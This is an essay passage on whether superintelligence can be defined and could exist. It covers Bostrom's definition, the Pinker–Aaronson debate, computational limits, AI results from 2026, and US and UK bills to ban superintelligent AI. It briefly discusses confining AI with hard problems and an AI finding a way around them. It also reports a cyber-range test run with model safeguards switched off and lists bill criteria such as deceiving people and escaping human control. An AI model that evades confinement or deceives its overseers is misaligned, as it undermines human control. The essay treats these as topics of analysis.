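### What a common factor can support

A common factor is most useful for predicting results that nobody has measured yet. For example, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from ordinary benchmarks, using a relationship they had worked out only from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They could not have done this if the factor were just an artifact of the arithmetic.

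A ranking of models by general capability is more reliable when the gap between them is large. Suppose two models' results on each of ten tests differ by their gap in general capability plus a separate random amount for each test, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the gap is 3, the more capable model has a 99.9 percent chance of leading on any one test and about a 99 percent chance of leading on all ten. If the gap is 0.5, those chances are 69 percent and 2.5 percent. When the gap is large, the more capable model will probably lead on every test, so how the tests are weighted hardly matters. When it is small, like the 2 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the order can easily reverse from one field to another.

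A common factor can't show when a system becomes general. Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal to use "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of correlations rather than any level of ability. But a model that is bad at everything fits that pattern as well as one that is good at everything, so the proposal would remove the threshold that most people want the term to mark.

The evidence is also limited to the kinds of systems and tests that produced it. A factor found in language models might not hold for robots, or for a future system built on different principles. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. If they did, that would support the "deep" explanation and make it more reasonable to extend the scale to new tasks. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training,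 so they can't easily tell which tests are unusual.

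## Whether superintelligence can be defined and could exist

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Such a system would be far ahead of people, and a ranking is most reliable when one system is far ahead. The definition doesn't mention a scale, but almost every term in it is open to interpretation.

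### Bostrom's definition phrase by phrase

Bostrom doesn't specify how large a margin "greatly exceeds" requires. In chess, people could agree on a number, such as a 750-point Elo lead, with which a player would be expected to score about 987 points in 1,000 games. In fields without a numerical scale, blind comparisons can serve instead. If judges who didn't know who had written two legal opinions preferred the machine's to the best lawyer's 99 times out of 100, few people would dispute that the machine was greatly better at writing them.

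The phrase is harder to apply where experts disagree about what counts as doing well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* gives the example of choosing when nobody knows how likely the possible outcomes are. One reasonable rule is to pick the action whose worst result is least bad. Another is to pick the action that would fall least short of the best choice in the worst case. Researchers don't agree on how to choose between such rules, so it isn't clear what being far better than people at this would mean.

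"Humans" could mean typical people or the best ones. Bostrom's 1998 definition referred to "the best human brains", and the strictest reading compares the system with the best person in each domain.

"Virtually all" allows some exceptions, but their share depends on how one divides the domains. A system that leads in 19 out of 20 domains leads in 95 percent. Splitting the remaining domain into five lowers that to 19 out of 24, or 79 percent. Only a system that leads in every domain keeps the same share however one divides them.

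The definition depends on human interests because someone has to choose the "domains of interest", but that choice doesn't determine how well anyone will do in them. People chose the decathlon's ten events and the tables that convert times and distances into points. The choice of tables can matter when two athletes are close. For example, new tables in the 1980s put Daley Thompson's 1984 total ahead of Jürgen Hingsen's, which the old tables had not done. But an athlete who broke the specialists' world records in all ten events would win under any sensible tables.

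Superintelligence can likewise be defined without a total score, as dominance over the best humans. A system is superintelligent if it beats the best human performance in every listed domain by a stated margin. Each comparison stays within one domain, so nobody has to weigh medicine against chess. This definition can't rank two superintelligences if each is ahead at something, but both still meet it.

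### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms a superintelligence could take. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer.

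Measuring speed takes only a clock, though some people would not call speed intelligence. Dominitz and Manski say that a computer that calculates faster than a person is just a device, like an abacus. That is true of a machine that does one step in someone else's reasoning, but less plausible of one that does a lawyer's whole job in a minute. A collective doesn't need a new scale either, since one can measure how many ordinary problems it solves and how well.

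A difference in the quality of intelligence can appear on a familiar scale, though it seems to need a new one because it is supposed to be a difference in kind, like the one between people and chimpanzees. In 1999 Kasparov won an online chess game against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to discuss and vote on each move and had strong young players advising them. Their numbers and extra time did not make up for his greater skill.

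A test of quality could similarly check whether a machine still does better than a large, well-organized team with plenty of time. We would need a new scale only to measure how much better the machine was, or to judge work that people couldn't check.

### The debate between Pinker and Aaronson

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". He said that most accounts of AGI are either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, treating intelligence as a power to solve any problem. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, so he concluded that there are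 as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition, but he described an AI that he thought nearly everyone would call superintelligent, one that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks 1,000 times faster. At that speed, a year of thought takes less than nine hours, so if the AI started with what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In principle, it could work by simulating Einstein's brain. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He argued that if this would count as superintelligence, whether anyone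 can build it is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

Pinker replied that the example only postponed defining the word. He added that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was wrong about quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he said that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. A machine that gave such advice in seconds would not seem superintelligent to Pinker.

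This is a good objection to using Einstein alone, and Bostrom's definition would probably exclude him too. However fast he thought, he wouldn't outperform the best surgeons, poets and chess players without first learning their fields, and perhaps not even then. Aaronson's larger group is a much better example. If it included the best person in every field, it would match the best human work in all of them and finish it 1,000 times faster.

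Pinker also argued that speed is of little use in science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, searching 1,000 times faster only reaches theories about 10 bits more complex. Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. That seems right, since Einstein didn't find relativity by going through every possible theory.

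### IQ at the extremes

Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* began with a question from the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker had defended the general factor, g, as a valid measure of differences between people, and Constantin asked why it couldn't also apply to minds well beyond the human range.

Pinker answered that g describes variation among humans and does not explain how minds work. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars, which exists because cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems too. He said that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could remember strings of digits far better than any person.

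A high IQ score is a sign of other abilities only because those abilities go together in people, and they need not go together in a program that just stores digits. This is a strong argument against describing a superintelligence as a machine with an IQ of 1,000, but it doesn't apply to a definition that compares performance in each domain directly. Pinker also compared g to the overall score in the pentathlon, and called extrapolating from it to a "superathlete" a fantasy. But someone who outswam, outfenced and outshot every specialist would surely deserve that name without any extrapolation.

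### From "incoherent" to "impossible"

Pinker then explained that he called superintelligence incoherent in the sense that it was not "physically realizable". He said one could define it and even recognize it, just as one can define a perpetual motion machine. He compared it to Superman's powers, which people imagined without any account of how a body could produce them.

Aaronson pointed out that this was a different claim. He calls a concept coherent if we could recognize an example of it, so the concept of a perpetual motion machine is coherent even though such a machine is presumably impossible. Saying that nothing could satisfy a definition requires evidence about the world, and Aaronson thought the evidence suggested that superintelligence is possible. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply restricted the size of the human brain, and evolution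 didn't select for skill at number theory, so it would be surprising if the brain were close to the best that physics allows.

Pinker answered that even one task, such as driving, can be extremely hard. He also recalled the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which were physically possible but would have been very difficult to build for little benefit. Similarly, he saw no economic reason to duplicate a whole human being. Aaronson thought this was mostly an argument about timing, since a 19th-century skeptic could have said the same about a single device that played music, kept a calendar and did difficult calculations.

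Aaronson had the stronger argument about definition. Pinker's remaining point, that separate tools might always be more worth building than one system for everything, was reasonable in 2022. He noted then that people had the language model GPT-3 write legal briefs only to show how well it could fake them. Companies have since found it profitable to build single models that draft legal documents, write software and do advanced mathematics, though these models are not superintelligent.

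### Ceilings, hard problems and slow experiments

Some limits apply to every agent, however intelligent. They prevent an agent from far outperforming people only if people are already close to those limits.

In tic-tac-toe, two careful players always draw, so even AIXI could not "greatly exceed" a careful child's performance. This is one reason the definition needs the word "virtually". To rule out superintelligence altogether, critics would have to show that people perform near the best possible level in many of the domains they care about. Chess programs suggest that this is hard to judge by watching people.

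Other limits come from *computational hardness*. In Pebblebed's essay *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, the software engineer Keith Adams argues that no theorem can establish what "intelligence" can do, because the word, unlike "hardness", has no technical meaning. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case, and nearly all specialists believe that none exists. If they are right, no machine can always find an answer quickly, however clever it is. Adams suggests using such problems to confine AI, as cryptographers use hard problems to protect messages.

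One of Adams's examples is choosing the most valuable selection of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit. With 100 items, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible selections. A computer that checked a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years to try them all, and a computer 1,000 times faster would still need about 40 million years.

But computational hardness rules out less than these figures suggest. If every item weighs a whole number of kilograms and the bag holds 50, a textbook method can find the best selection in about 5,000 steps by considering the items one at a time and recording the best value so far for each total weight. The problem stays hard only when the numbers have many digits, and even then good approximations are often easy to find. Hard problems also limit people at least as much as machines, so they don't prevent a machine from being far more capable than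 people.

The proposal to confine AI has a related weakness. A hard problem stops an AI only if the AI has to solve it, and there may be an easier way around. Adams also goes too far in saying that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence. Leike and Hutter proved several about Legg and Hutter's formula, although these have little bearing on what a real machine could do.

Pinker raised a third limit, that science has to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten years, five spent thinking and five waiting for results. Thinking 1,000 times faster would shorten it only to just over five years. A researcher who thought that fast and also chose experiments well enough to need only a tenth as many would finish in about six months. So waiting for results severely limits the gains from speed alone, but it limits the gains from better judgment less, and it hardly affects fields such as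 mathematics.

### Decisions with missing data

Dominitz and Manski see missing data as a reason not to expect too much of superintelligence. They analyzed a May 2024 poll in which 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump for president. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people the pollsters approached had responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, Trump's actual support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. A larger poll with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

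Medical trials have a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Narrowing the range requires either a different kind of data or an assumption, for example that people who don't answer polls vote like similar people who do. Stronger assumptions give more definite answers but are less believable.

This limits any intelligence, since no amount of thought can extract information that the data don't contain. Machines might still do much better than people within that limit. A better analyst might find more believable assumptions, or think of a cheap way to follow up with the people who didn't answer.

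Dominitz and Manski doubt that machines built on current methods will do this. They found that machine learning researchers mostly fill gaps in data by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, and they found no examples of researchers using the weaker assumptions they recommend. But how researchers fill gaps in their datasets is poor evidence of what a general model could do when someone asks it to analyze a poll. Such a model could read Dominitz and Manski's papers and calculate the ranges they recommend. They don't rule out superintelligence, and they accept that some new kind of AI might one day find an approach that no human would think of.

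### Bodies and complex systems

Some philosophers think intelligence requires a body. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, argued that people understand the world largely through physical skills and a feel for the situation, and that nobody can write these down as a set of rules.

The argument was aimed at programs that followed written rules, but current models learn from examples. Even if a body is necessary, engineers could put the system in a robot. Language models are a borderline case, because they have no bodies but learn from text by people who do. Lacking a body may leave them with a poor grasp of some physical tasks, but it hasn't kept them from advanced mathematics. The argument is more plausible as a prediction about which domains will be hardest for machines than as a proof that they can't succeed in the others.

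Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that general machine intelligence is impossible. They hold that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that computers can run only mathematical models. In their view, nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer.

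If this is right, it undermines Aaronson's example, which assumes that a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain, but not Bostrom's definition, which concerns only performance. Aircraft fly without copying birds, a comparison that both Pinker and Aaronson make. Developers can also train a network to have an ability without first having a mathematical theory of it, just as evolution produced the brain without one.

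Landgrebe and Smith also confuse predicting a system with producing one like it. Nobody can predict the weather a year ahead, but a computer can simulate a year of realistic weather. Likewise, a machine could say something sensible without predicting what a particular person would say. Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would never master human language, but the conversational ability of current models is strong evidence against that.

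### The systems of 2026

AI systems have already done things that no person had managed. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that no method can calculate the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only moderately with the size of the table. This limit applies to the AI systems that proved it as much as to anyone else. In the same month AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

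These proofs strictly meet the "exceeds" part of Bostrom's definition, because the best specialists had tried for decades and failed. They are weaker evidence that a system greatly exceeds people in mathematics as a whole, which also involves choosing good questions and building theories. P versus NP itself is still open, but this doesn't count against the machines, since people haven't solved it either. Where people guided the work, they deserve part of the credit, and the "system" that outperformed earlier mathematicians includes them.

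Computer security is a second example. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. They had no human help, and the institute had not planted a deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. But nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of expert skill at a very low price. Showing that the models greatly exceed the best human intruders would require testing the models and those people on the same network.

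AI systems have achieved superhuman results in some domains, but none yet meets the "virtually all" part of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra did badly at software engineering in Kan and colleagues' tests, and neither it nor Claude Fable 5.2 met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The achievements of different systems can't be added together to meet the definition unless the systems work together well enough to count as a collective.

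### Superintelligence in legislation

Lawmakers have started to write their own definitions. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in both the United States and Britain seek to ban superintelligent AI. An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would instead require developers of advanced AI to take part in government testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025.

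In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used broader wording than the bill itself, which Stan (2026) paraphrases in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

| Definition | How good | How broad | Other conditions |
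|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "greatly exceeds" humans | "virtually all domains of interest" | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | "match or exceed" humans | "most domains or tasks" | It must also work autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | "match or exceed" humans | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Being able to disempower humanity is enough by itself |
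| Sanders and Casar's bill | Beats humans | Most domains or tasks | Being able to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself |

All three legislative definitions set a much lower standard of performance than Bostrom's. A system that was slightly better than people in 60 domains out of 100 and useless in the other 40 would satisfy "most" but not "virtually all". "Match or exceed" would even include a machine that was only as good as people, which most writers would call AGI. The definitions also don't specify which people the system is compared with. Today's best models probably match a typical adult across "a broad range" of written tasks, so the wording of the summary might already cover them, but they don't match the best expert in most fields.

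The Senate bill is narrower in that a system must meet all its conditions, but broader in that it includes AI that people could "easily" modify to meet them. A model might therefore count before anyone had built the software that would let it work on its own. This vagueness would do limited harm, since the bill uses the term mainly to tell officials what to study and plan for. Developers have a much greater need to know what the term covers under Sanders and Casar's bill, which includes prison sentences of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that that bill is unlikely to pass soon.

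The clause about disempowering humanity avoids the problem of defining intelligence. It could cover a system that was dangerous in only a few fields, and it excludes a brilliant system that lacked that power. But nobody can safely test directly whether a system could disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer it from other signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several "precursor characteristics" in the bill, including the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Regulators could test for each of these separately.

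Developers also can't be sure what a system will be able to do until they have trained it. According to Stan, Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had set rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold for testing is ten times higher. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, but it doesn't measure how intelligent the trained system will be.
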